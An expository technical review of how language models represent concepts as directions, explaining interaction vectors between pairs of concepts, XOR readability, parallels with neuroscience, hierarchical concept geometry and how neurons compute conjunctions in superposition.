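# Interactions between concept representations in language models: conjunctive and conditional concept directions

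## Concept directions and the assumption that they add

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of several thousand numbers. A series of layers then revises these vectors, and each layer can use information from earlier tokens. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*. Interpretability researchers try to work out what an activation encodes, for example that the text is in French, that a character is lying, or that a request is harmful.

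Researchers usually describe an activation as a list of concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own *concept direction*, a vector in activation space along which activations shift when the concept is present, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of the work they reviewed uses methods that assume the hypothesis without testing it. How much a list of concepts leaves out depends on how well the hypothesis holds when several concepts occur together.

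### The linear representation hypothesis

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

where $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is a vector of length one for concept $i$, and the coefficient $a_i$ is the strength of that concept in the present text. For most concepts in most texts $a_i$ is zero.

The idea of concept directions predates today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the vectors of an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if adding one fixed vector turned male words into female ones. This arithmetic was unreliable. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of such analogies on one test but under 30 percent on a larger one.

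Lee and colleagues also separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses lies along a straight direction, from a weak form, in which some features do. The strong form is false, since some models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak form is close to unfalsifiable, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. They therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. The circle of weekdays concerns the shape of a single concept. Whether one concept alters the direction of another is a separate question, and a model could be linear in either respect but not the other.

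### Finding a direction and using it

The simplest way to find a concept direction is the *difference in means*, which is the average activation over texts with the concept minus the average over texts without it. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) use this method in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They built 1,280 syllogisms (two premises and a conclusion), varying whether the argument was valid and whether the conclusion was true in the real world. They ran models on each syllogism and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. Then, at every layer, they subtracted the average activation where the model answered "invalid" from the average where it answered "valid".

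*Steering* means adding the resulting vector to the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the validity vector when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this flipped nearly every answer when applied at late layers and almost none at early ones.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a concept from a weighted sum of activation coordinates. Training picks the weights that best separate the two classes, so they need not point along the vector by which activations shift with the concept. A concept is *linearly readable* if a probe can predict it, but Lee and colleagues stress that the model may not use the information. They also describe a case in which the probes' accuracy depended on the choice of concept. Nanda and colleagues trained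 probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for a disc's colour were right 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move reached 99 percent. A disc's colour follows from its ownership and whose turn it is, so the property that the probes predicted poorly was a combination of two others.

With a direction in hand, one can also read a concept straight off an activation by taking the inner product with $v_j$. On the additive picture this gives

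$$\langle x, v_j\rangle = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \langle v_i, v_j\rangle,$$

the coefficient one wants plus a leak from every other active concept whose direction overlaps with $v_j$. The overlap can be large. Bertolazzi and colleagues found average cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.64 between the validity and plausibility vectors (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and adding the plausibility vector made models change their verdicts on validity. Some of that overlap may come from sorting examples by the models' own answers, which lean on plausibility. But the range includes runs in which the models reasoned step by step and the bias had mostly gone, so sorting cannot account for all of it. Overlap of this kind is still compatible with perfect addition. At a cosine of 0.6, one unit of plausibility raises the validity reading by 0.6 even if neither concept alters the other's vector.

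The difference in means for a concept A also depends on the choice of texts. Suppose concept B occurs in 80 percent of the texts that contain A and in 20 percent of those that do not. If the concepts add, the difference in means for A is $v_A + 0.6\,v_B$. A *four-cell design*, a dataset with every combination of the two concepts being present or absent, removes the $v_B$ term when each combination has the same number of texts.

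### More concepts than dimensions

A 4,000-dimensional space can hold only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, and a language model presumably tracks far more concepts than that. In the proposed solution, *superposition*, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so each active concept adds very little error to the reading of any other. With 50 unit-strength concepts active at once, the typical combined error is about 0.11, which is tolerable. With thousands active, the error would be too large for the readings to be reliable. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most coefficients are zero.

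A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant to recover these directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry, called a *latent*, has an activation strength and a decoder direction, which is the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activation. The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up steered the model towards writing about the bridge. The decoder can only add fixed vectors in varying amounts, so an SAE assumes that concepts combine by addition. If two concepts produce something beyond their sum, the SAE has to use another latent for the difference or leave it as error.

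### The additive assumption

The assumption is that each concept contributes the same vector regardless of which other concepts are present. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) calls this *additive linearity* and distinguishes it from two weaker properties that often go by the same name. Linear separability requires only that a probe can tell the values of a concept apart. The existence of a concept direction requires that the concept correspond to a direction in the space. Additive linearity requires that, for any change of a concept from value $a$ to value $b$, one fixed vector account for the change in every pair of inputs that differ only in that respect. Some statements of the hypothesis are looser. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a property needs only a single direction along which the projection of the activation rises as the property becomes more present, and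 the projection can rise by different amounts in different contexts.

The assumption can be tested with two concepts. If it holds and $m_0$ is the mean activation with neither concept present, the mean with both present must be $m_0 + v_A + v_B$. Any remainder, called the interaction vector, must be zero. Difference in means cannot detect a violation by itself, because it returns a single vector for A whether or not A's direction changes when B is present. If each combination of A and B present or absent has the same number of examples, that vector is the average of A's direction without B and A's direction with B.

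Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, turn the same idea into a definition of a compositional concept. A representation $R$, which assigns a vector to every concept, is compositional for concepts $A$ and $B$ if there are positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with

$$R(A \text{ and } B) = \alpha\, R(A) + \beta\, R(B).$$

If concepts add, the vector for "red sphere" is a weighted sum of the vectors for "red" and "sphere". One test of this assumption used the mean embedding of each labelled concept as its vector, then trained a linear model to predict a combination from the cosines between a sample and the vectors for its parts. Mean average precision, a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, was 1.000 for simple coloured shapes, 0.808 for birds by colour and size, and 0.625 for factual statements by topic and truth. With random vectors, it was 0.568,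 0.445 and 0.461.

These scores favour addition, most clearly for the shapes, but the test is lenient. A threshold on a sum easily picks out a category like "red and sphere", so a model that also had a separate "red sphere" vector would pass too. The test can also understate addition if the directions are extracted poorly. When Stein and colleagues extracted directions by principal component analysis, which finds the axes of greatest variation, adding "white birds" and "small birds" did not give small white birds. Averages over labelled images did much better on the same set, so the extraction method was at least partly at fault.

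### One vector each for 1,036 concepts

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) makes the best recent case for single directions. They chose 1,036 concepts that matter for AI safety and paired each with an opposite, such as genuine goal pursuit against reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). One or two sentences defined each contrast. Two language models then wrote shared setups and, from each setup, two stories, one for each side of the contrast, so that the cast and situation stayed fixed. Crossing the pairs with five languages and ten genres gave 2,072,000 stories for about $500. They ran the stories through six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, skipped the first 50 tokens of each story, averaged the activations over the rest, and took the difference between the means for the two sides.

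The vectors are reproducible. Two vectors built from separate halves of the stories had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. Vectors built from only eight stories per side classified unseen stories fairly well, but the cosine between two such vectors was only 0.39 to 0.47. A direction can therefore classify well even when it is estimated imprecisely.

Scherbakov and colleagues also tested the vectors on text that wasn't written for the purpose, searching 128,000 real chats and as many web passages. For each side of each contrast, they kept the 128 highest-scoring texts, and another language model judged whether the marked words expressed the concept. The judge confirmed roughly half of the candidates. In all three model families, every concept had at least one confirmed example, and at least 1,025 of the 1,036 concepts had sixteen or more. The search shows that the vectors can be used to find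 examples of their concepts, but it provides much less evidence of how often they respond to something else.

Steering also worked broadly. On neutral prompts for 1,035 of the pairs, the judge rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for staying on topic and for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low, averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at the best settings. At the highest steering strength, 47 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers became repetitive when steered towards the opposite of the named concept. In a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts engineered to extract harmful answers, steering along safety concepts cut Qwen3-8B's mean harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, while steering along random directions cut it to 0.377. The effect was smaller in Llama and slight in Gemma, where the attacks had rarely succeeded even without steering.

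Many of the vectors lie close together. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy against indifference, and 46 dimensions hold 90 percent of the squared length of the whole set. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the gap between each concept's vector and its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the measurement noise, so the vectors are distinct rather than the same direction measured twice. Their readings are still not independent, and the researchers warn that a high reading for one concept may come from a nearby one.

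The study's transfer check bears on the additive assumption. The researchers left out one group of stories, built a concept vector from the rest, and compared it with one built from the omitted group. AUROC in the table is the probability that the vector ranks a random story with the concept above a random story with its opposite; 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover the medians for three models.

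| Group left out | AUROC on that group | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One of the two story-writing models | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

Changing the context barely affects classification, but it does shift the direction. For the two story-writing models, the shift is well beyond sampling noise, since vectors from random halves of the same size agree at 0.99. Language has a separate, measurable effect. The contrast in Mandarin stories differs from the contrast in the other four languages by a vector 9 to 12 percent as long as the concept vector. The near-perfect AUROC is weaker evidence than it looks, because word counts alone separate the two sides of the typical English pair with an AUROC of 0.986.

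A fixed vector is thus a good first approximation across languages, genres and authors. The design did not combine the 1,036 concepts with one another, so it could not show whether, for instance, the vector for deception stays the same when the deceiver is also afraid.

### What a list can lose

Bleach and ammonia are both cleaning products, but mixing them produces a poisonous gas that neither gives off alone. If a list of the concepts in a sentence about mixing them contains only "bleach" and "ammonia", it leaves out the danger. The list needs a third entry that appears only when both are present.

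"Unpredictable" is praise when it describes a film's plot but a warning when it describes a car's brakes. If the word shifted activations by the same vector in both cases, something other than that vector would have to account for the difference in meaning.

The last example is from Wattenberg and Viégas. The sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector represents a scene containing both animals, but the sum is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara is perched on the duck. Keeping track of who has which role is the problem of binding. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) makes the same point with digits. The sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 are indistinguishable if they are represented only as sets of numbers. One could give every pairing of digit and position its own concept, such as "2 in first place", but the list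 of concepts would grow with every combination and would not show that "2 in first place" and "2 in third place" concern the same digit.

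## What a conjunctive or conditional direction looks like

Texts about cleaning can mention only bleach, only ammonia, both, or neither. The average activation of each of these four groups is a point in activation space. If the two concepts add, the four points are the corners of a parallelogram, so any three determine the fourth. A conjunctive or conditional direction appears as a gap between the corner predicted from the other three groups and the actual average for texts that mention both.

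### Four means and a remainder

Call the concepts A and B. Let $m_{10}$ be the mean activation with A present and B absent, $m_{01}$ the mean with only B, $m_{11}$ the mean with both and $m_{00}$ the mean with neither. Three differences describe how the four points lie relative to one another:

$$u = m_{10}-m_{00},\qquad v = m_{01}-m_{00},\qquad w = m_{11}-m_{10}-m_{01}+m_{00}.$$

Here $u$ is the effect of A when B is absent, $v$ is the effect of B when A is absent, and $w$ is the interaction vector, so that $m_{11} = m_{00}+u+v+w$.

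Among the texts that contain B, A's direction is

$$m_{11}-m_{01} = u+w.$$

So A has two *conditional directions*, $u$ without B and $u+w$ with B. Similarly, B's direction is $v$ without A and $v+w$ with A. Equivalently, activations move along an additional *conjunctive direction*, $w$, when both concepts are present. Both descriptions fit the same four points, so we can't choose between them from the means alone.

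Which state counts as "absent" is also a convention. If a researcher relabels implausible statements as the ones that have the property, $w$ changes sign and $u$ becomes $u+w$, but the length of $w$ stays the same.

With equal numbers of texts in the four groups, the difference in means for A is $u + w/2$. This includes half the interaction $w$, but the interaction can't be detected from the difference alone. If B occurs in 80 percent of the texts with A and 20 percent of those without, the difference is $u + 0.6\,v + 0.8\,w$.

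### A worked example

If $m_{00}$ is at the origin of a three-dimensional space and $u = (2,0,0)$, $v = (0,2,0)$ and $w = (0,0,1)$, the four means are $(0,0,0)$, $(2,0,0)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(2,2,1)$. A's direction is $(2,0,0)$ without B and $(2,0,1)$ with B. The cosine between them is $4/(2\sqrt5) \approx 0.894$, an angle of about 27 degrees. The balanced difference in means is $(2,0,0.5)$, which has a cosine of about 0.97 with each conditional direction, so a researcher who compared it with either one would see little sign of a problem.

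Now take the interaction away, so that the fourth mean is $(2,2,0)$. A linear probe can still pick out the texts with both concepts: the first two coordinates sum to 4 for those texts and to 2 or less for the others, so a threshold of 3 separates them. Exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of A and B is present, is different. Any weighted sum of coordinates gives each mean a score $s$, and when $w=0$ the scores obey

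$$s_{10}+s_{01}=s_{00}+s_{11}.$$

An XOR probe would need both scores on the left to be above its threshold and both on the right to be below it, which is impossible. It can classify three of the four groups correctly, for instance by detecting "A or B", but its accuracy can't exceed 75 percent when the groups are the same size and have the same spread around their means.

Restoring $w=(0,0,1)$ removes this limit. Adding the first two coordinates and subtracting four times the third gives scores of 0, 2, 2 and 0 for neither, A alone, B alone and both. A threshold of 1 on this score computes XOR perfectly.

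That describes only the means, and individual activations scatter around them. If every coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, this XOR probe is right about 99 percent of the time. At 0.3 it is right about 78 percent of the time, while a probe for A on the first coordinate is still right more than 99.9 percent of the time. An XOR accuracy near 75 percent can therefore mean either that $w$ is zero or that it is short compared with the scatter. Conversely, sampling noise gives an estimated $w$ some length even when the true $w$ is zero.

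### A readable AND and a dedicated AND

A probe can detect two concepts together when the model has no direction for their combination, because a threshold on the sum of A and B computes AND even when $w=0$.

Averaging is no safer. With four groups of equal size, the mean activation with both concepts minus the mean of all the other texts is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(u+v)+w.$$

This vector is nonzero even when $w$ is zero, and steering with it would just add some of A and some of B. In the worked example, which has a separate conjunctive direction, the vector's cosine with $w$ is only 0.47.

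A stricter criterion requires a direction along which activations have the same value in three of the groups (neither, A alone, B alone) and a different value when both concepts are present. In the example, the third coordinate is 0, 0, 0 and 1. This is impossible when $w=0$, because the equation for the scores then gives $s_{11}=s_{10}+s_{01}-s_{00}$, so if the three scores on the right are equal, $s_{11}$ equals them too.

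Even if a direction passes, we can't tell from that alone whether the model represents AND or XOR. The same four means also fit if A contributes $u+w/2$, B contributes $v+w/2$, and a third feature contributes $-w/2$ whenever exactly one of them is present. The AND and XOR features point in opposite directions, so distinguishing them requires knowing how the model computes the value or how later layers use it.

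### Where the interaction vector points

If $w$ is parallel to $u$, B changes the strength of A's effect but not the line it lies along. For example, with $w=-u/4$, A's vector is three quarters as long when B is present, and a linear probe still cannot read XOR. The cosine between A's conditional directions is exactly 1, so a researcher who compared only cosines would miss the interaction. If $w$ points against $u$ and is longer than $u$, B reverses the direction of A. A linear probe can then read XOR, but no single linear probe can read A itself across both conditions.

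If $w$ lies elsewhere in the plane of $u$ and $v$, the most natural case is saturation, in which the two concepts together move the activation less than the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect is $m_{11}-m_{00} = pu+qv$, where $p=q=1$ is exact addition. For positive $p$ and $q$, XOR becomes readable only when $p+q$ falls below 1. The mean for both concepts then lies inside the triangle formed by the other three means, so AND is no longer readable. Mild saturation, such as $p=q=0.75$, rotates A's direction when B is present but does not make XOR readable.

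These trade-offs follow a general rule. There are seven ways to divide four points in a plane into two non-empty groups. If no three of the points lie on a line, a straight line can make all but one of these divisions. The impossible division is XOR under exact addition, AND under severe saturation, and A itself when B reverses A.

If $w$ has a component outside the plane of $u$ and $v$, the restriction disappears. A linear probe can then separate the four means in every possible way, so A, B, AND, OR and XOR are all readable at once. This case best fits the phrase "a new conjunctive direction", but the component can arise without any part of the network being devoted to the combination. A ceiling on one coordinate is enough. Suppose one coordinate rises to 1 when either concept is present and cannot go higher, and another equals the number of concepts present. For neither, A alone, B alone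 and both, the first coordinate is 0, 1, 1, 1 and the second is 0, 1, 1, 2. Twice the first minus the second gives 0, 1, 1, 0, which is XOR.

### Two tests from neuroscience

Neuroscientists worked out much of this geometry for recordings from the brain, with the firing rates of neurons in place of activation coordinates. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task, a property known as *mixed selectivity*. In the notation used here, neuron $i$ has the mean response

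$$m_{00,i} + u_i a + v_i b + w_i\,ab,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A neuron with pure selectivity has only $u_i$ or only $v_i$. Linear mixed selectivity means that both are nonzero and $w_i$ is zero. Nonlinear mixed selectivity means that $w_i$ is nonzero, so the neuron's response to one aspect depends on the other.

The distinction affects what the next neuron can learn. A neuron that sums its inputs and fires above a threshold cannot learn to respond only when two cues match unless some of its inputs have nonlinear mixed selectivity, because the task is XOR with the answers swapped. Rotating the space can turn pure selectivity into linear mixed selectivity, but no linear transformation can make a zero $w$ nonzero. *XOR readability*, the accuracy of a linear probe for XOR, is therefore a test for interaction. Probes have found this interaction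 in language models even for pairs of concepts with no obvious connection.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, generalised this test and added another. Their *shattering dimensionality* is a linear decoder's accuracy averaged over all ways of splitting the experimental conditions into two equal halves. With four conditions there are three such splits: A, B and XOR. Their other measure, cross-condition generalization performance, asks whether a decoder works in conditions that were missing from its training. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*

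 illustrates the idea with coloured shapes. In that paper's example, a decoder learns to tell circles from triangles using red shapes only, and the test is whether it can do the same for blue ones. For concepts in a language model, the *cross-condition test* trains a probe for A on texts without B and tests it on texts with B.

The effect of an interaction on this test follows from the four means. Take the simplest probe, which uses $u$ as its weights and places its threshold halfway between $m_{00}$ and $m_{10}$. On texts with B, the gap between its average scores with and without A is

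$$u\cdot(u+w) = \lVert u\rVert^2 + u\cdot w.$$

If $w$ is orthogonal to $u$, the gap is the same as in training. The gap shrinks when $w$ points partly against $u$, and it becomes negative when $u\cdot w$ falls below $-\lVert u\rVert^2$. The cross-condition test result therefore depends on the component of $w$ along the probe, and a new direction outside the plane can leave it unchanged.

Bernardi and colleagues contrast several arrangements of the four points. On a square, decoders for both variables transfer to new conditions, but XOR is unreadable. If the points are placed at random in a high-dimensional space, a decoder can learn every split but performs at chance on new conditions. This is because $u\cdot w$ is close to $-\lVert u\rVert^2$ for independent random means, so the gap in the formula closes. A square with its corners pushed out of the plane allows both good transfer and a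 readable XOR. The worked example above is such a square.

They found a similar combination in monkeys. The animals saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The correct responses and rewards changed without warning between two contexts. This produced eight kinds of trial, which can be split into equal halves in 35 ways. In the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, decoders transferred across conditions for several variables at once, and shattering dimensionality was also high, so good transfer is not evidence that $w$ is zero.

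The table shows the example's results for different interaction vectors, ignoring scatter. The transferred probe is the simple one just described, and AUROC is the chance that it ranks a text with A above a text without A. In the last row, $v$ is $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ instead of $(0,2,0)$.

| Case | $w$ | Cosine of A's two directions | Best XOR accuracy | Accuracy of transferred probe | AUROC of transferred probe |
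|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact addition | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 75% | 100% | 1 |
| A weaker with B | (−0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 75% | 100% | 1 |
| A reversed by B | (−3, 0, 0) | −1 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Severe saturation | (−1.4, −1.4, 0) | 0.39 | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| New direction | (0, 0, 1) | 0.89 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Overlap, exact addition | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 75% | 50% | 1 |

Accuracy well below 50 percent is more informative than accuracy at 50 percent. On balanced data, a probe with a misplaced threshold can score 50 percent by giving the same answer for every text, but to score well below that it must rank the texts the wrong way round. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained to tell from neural activity whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. The decoder scored 0.73 when applied to the position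 of the prey the person had chosen, and 0.32 for the prey the person had not chosen. The paper interprets the low score as an inverted axis.

Conditional directions can also become more alike with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, colours signalled one of two contexts, blue against green in one set of stimuli and pink against khaki in another. Early in learning, the neurons' preferences for context in the two sets were not significantly correlated (−0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other. An interaction between two variables may therefore reflect how far learning has progressed.

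### Overlap without interaction

Overlap is a relation between $u$ and $v$, and interaction is a nonzero $w$. Either can occur without the other. In the worked example, $u$ and $v$ are at right angles and $w$ is nonzero. In the last row of the table, $u$ and $v$ have a cosine of 0.6 and the concepts add exactly. The transferred probe still fails in that row, because B alone scores 2.4, above the threshold of 2, so the probe classifies every text with B as containing A. But it ranks every text with A above every text without A, so a higher threshold would fix it.

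Bertolazzi and colleagues' study of logical validity and plausibility is a good test of the distinction because their syllogisms cover all four combinations of valid or invalid and plausible or implausible. Their validity and plausibility vectors overlapped strongly, but the validity vector overlapped much less with vectors for control concepts. Its cosine similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 with the vector for whether one term is more general than another, and −0.12 to −0.17 with the vector for harmlessness. The overlap between validity and plausibility is therefore not a by-product of using yes-or-no tasks or similar vocabulary.

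The models' answers showed the corresponding bias. These are the accuracies when the models answered without reasoning step by step:

| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100% | 97.3% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0% | 97.1% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias as a content effect, which is the average accuracy lost when plausibility and validity point to different answers. The content effect was 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.213 for Qwen3-14B. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, each 0.1 increase in cosine was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect.

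Overlapping directions that simply add could produce a bias like this without any interaction. Suppose a model answers "valid" when a score passes a threshold, and the score is the sum of a validity term, a plausibility term and normally distributed noise. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, accuracy on the other three combinations of validity and plausibility then predicts 97 percent accuracy on valid syllogisms with plausible conclusions. The observed accuracy was 100 percent, but the percentages imply only 75 test items for that combination, so the difference is two or three answers. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts 80 percent and the observed accuracy was 97 percent, so a sum may not fully explain that model's answers. However, the calculation depends on the assumed noise, and answers are only indirect evidence about activations.

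A direct check would compare the mean activations of the four cells. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not make this comparison. They derived their validity vector from syllogisms and their plausibility vector from a separate task in which the models judged only the conclusions, so the two vectors show overlap but do not determine $w$.

Two further results suggest that overlap is only part of the explanation. Reasoning step by step cut the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 0.096, but across models it did not significantly change the cosine between the vectors. The researchers also reduced the bias by adding one fixed vector, the mean activation on the validity task minus the mean on the plausibility task, scaled by 1.5. The content effect in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and accuracy rose from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts all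 four means equally and leaves $u$, $v$ and $w$ at that layer unchanged, so the improvement must have come from how later layers responded to the shift.

### Nested concepts

Some pairs of concepts do not fill all four cells. Let A be "animal" and B be "mammal". A stone is neither, a trout is only an animal, and a dog is both, but nothing is a mammal without being an animal, so $m_{01}$ does not exist. One can still measure $u$, the step from non-animals to animals, and $m_{11}-m_{10}$, the step from other animals to mammals. The second step equals $v+w$, but $v$ and $w$ cannot be separated without $m_{01}$, however much data one has, so the question of whether "animal" and "mammal" interact in the sense used here has no answer.

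Nested concepts may still have a regular geometry. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies this geometry in the unembedding, the vectors a model uses to compute the probability of each possible next token. It starts from the requirement that moving an activation along the "animal" direction should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between, say, mammals and birds. This requires all animal words to have the same inner product with the "animal" vector, and the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors to be at right angles to it.

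From this requirement Park and colleagues derive that a parent's vector is orthogonal to the child's vector minus the parent's:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}.$$

For example, "animal" could be $(1,0)$ and "mammal" $(1,1)$. The vector for the more specific concept is the vector for the general one plus a refinement at a right angle to it. The two concept vectors overlap, with a cosine of 0.71, as expected, since every mammal is an animal. The right angles hold under a particular inner product, which gives a concept the same vector whether it is measured in contexts or in output words. Park and colleagues tested the prediction on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and found the expected pattern in Gemma-2B. The published version adds a test on LLaMA-3.

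Researchers dispute how much this pattern reveals about hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation. Words close together in WordNet's tree appear near each other in text more often, and this association falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. If the inner product of two word vectors depends only on that distance, then "animal" has the same inner product with "bird" as with "fish", because each is one step away. The difference between "bird" and "fish" is therefore orthogonal to "animal".

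Nava and Wyart also prove that, under this assumption, the main axes of variation separate broad branches before narrow ones. In their tree of organisms, one axis splits plants from animals, and later axes split birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec, an early method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding. Word2vec has no layers that could process a hierarchy, so the same pattern in Gemma is weak evidence that Gemma has a mechanism for processing one.

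The unembedding also covers only single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, and examines hierarchies among such entities in the intermediate layers. The same cell is missing there, so using activations instead does not make $w$ measurable for nested concepts.

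## How a network computes a conjunction

No linear transformation can turn a zero interaction vector into a nonzero one, so a conjunctive direction has to come from a nonlinear step. In each layer of a language model, this step can happen in attention, which moves information between tokens, or in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the activation at each token separately. An MLP consists of thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by the result and adds the product to the activation. The simplest such nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

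### One neuron

Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when concepts A and B are present and 0 when they are absent. A neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

outputs 0 for neither concept, 0 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 1 for both. If its output vector is $o$, the neuron adds $o$ to the activation only when both concepts are present, so it adds exactly $o$ to the interaction vector $w$. With a bias of 0 instead of −1, the outputs would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is plain addition. The interaction comes entirely from the cut-off at zero.

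The neuron gets $a+b$ from the activation by using the sum of two readout vectors, one for A and one for B, as its input weights. The readings $a$ and $b$ must each be close to 0 or 1. If A gave a reading of 2, the neuron would output 1 even when B was absent, so a probe that only separates texts with A from texts without it is not enough. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard, which requires the reading to be within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every input.

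### Sharing neurons between pairs

With one neuron per pair, $m$ concepts need $m(m-1)/2$ neurons. A layer of 40,000 neurons could cover all the pairs of only 283 concepts. Hänni and colleagues call the task of computing every pairwise AND at once *universal AND*, and they solve it with far fewer neurons by letting each one serve many pairs:

1. For each neuron, pick a random subset of the concepts, including each concept with a small probability $p$. The neuron has weight 1 for the concepts in its subset and 0 for the rest.
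2. Set every bias to −1. A neuron then outputs the number of its concepts that are present, minus one, or zero if none are present.
3. To read "A and B", average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B.

Suppose there are 1,000 concepts, 10,000 neurons and $p = 0.05$. The concepts form 499,500 pairs, so the layer has about one neuron for every 50 pairs. Each neuron's subset contains about 50 concepts, and the two concepts in a pair share about 25 neurons. If three concepts are present in a text, the expected readout for "A and B" is as follows.

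| Concepts present | Expected readout |
|---|---|
| A, B and one other | 1.05 |
| A and two others | 0.10 |
| Three others | 0.007 |

In the second row, A alone brings each of the 25 neurons up to zero, and any other concept in a neuron's subset pushes it above zero. Each of the other two concepts is in about 5 percent of the subsets, which gives 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 easily separates the typical cases. It will get some cases wrong, because among so many pairs and contexts, some will happen to share too many neurons.

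The scheme depends on few concepts being present. If $N$ other concepts in a neuron's subset are present, the neuron outputs $\max(0, N-1)$ when neither A nor B is present, $N$ when only one of them is, and $N+1$ when both are. The interaction is 1 when $N=0$ and 0 otherwise. So the interaction in the readout equals the share of the pair's neurons that have no other concept present. That share is 95 percent with one other concept in the text but 0.7 percent with 98 others, when almost every neuron is already above its cut-off and the layer just adds its inputs.

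### How many neurons it takes

For a fixed limit on the number of concepts present, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of order

$$\frac{\log^8 m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough to read every pairwise AND to within $\varepsilon$, provided that each concept has its own input coordinate. This grows more slowly than any power of $m$, but it is not small at realistic sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that for a million concepts $\log^8 m$ is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$, using logarithms to base 2. If we take the formula at face value with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it beats one neuron per pair only above about three million concepts. It also leaves out a constant factor, so it can't tell an engineer how wide a layer should be.

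The worked example does much better than this because its readings only need to be good in typical texts, while the theorem covers every pair on every sufficiently sparse input. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues that researchers should state which kind of guarantee their claims about such layers establish, since one that holds on random inputs describes only typical use.

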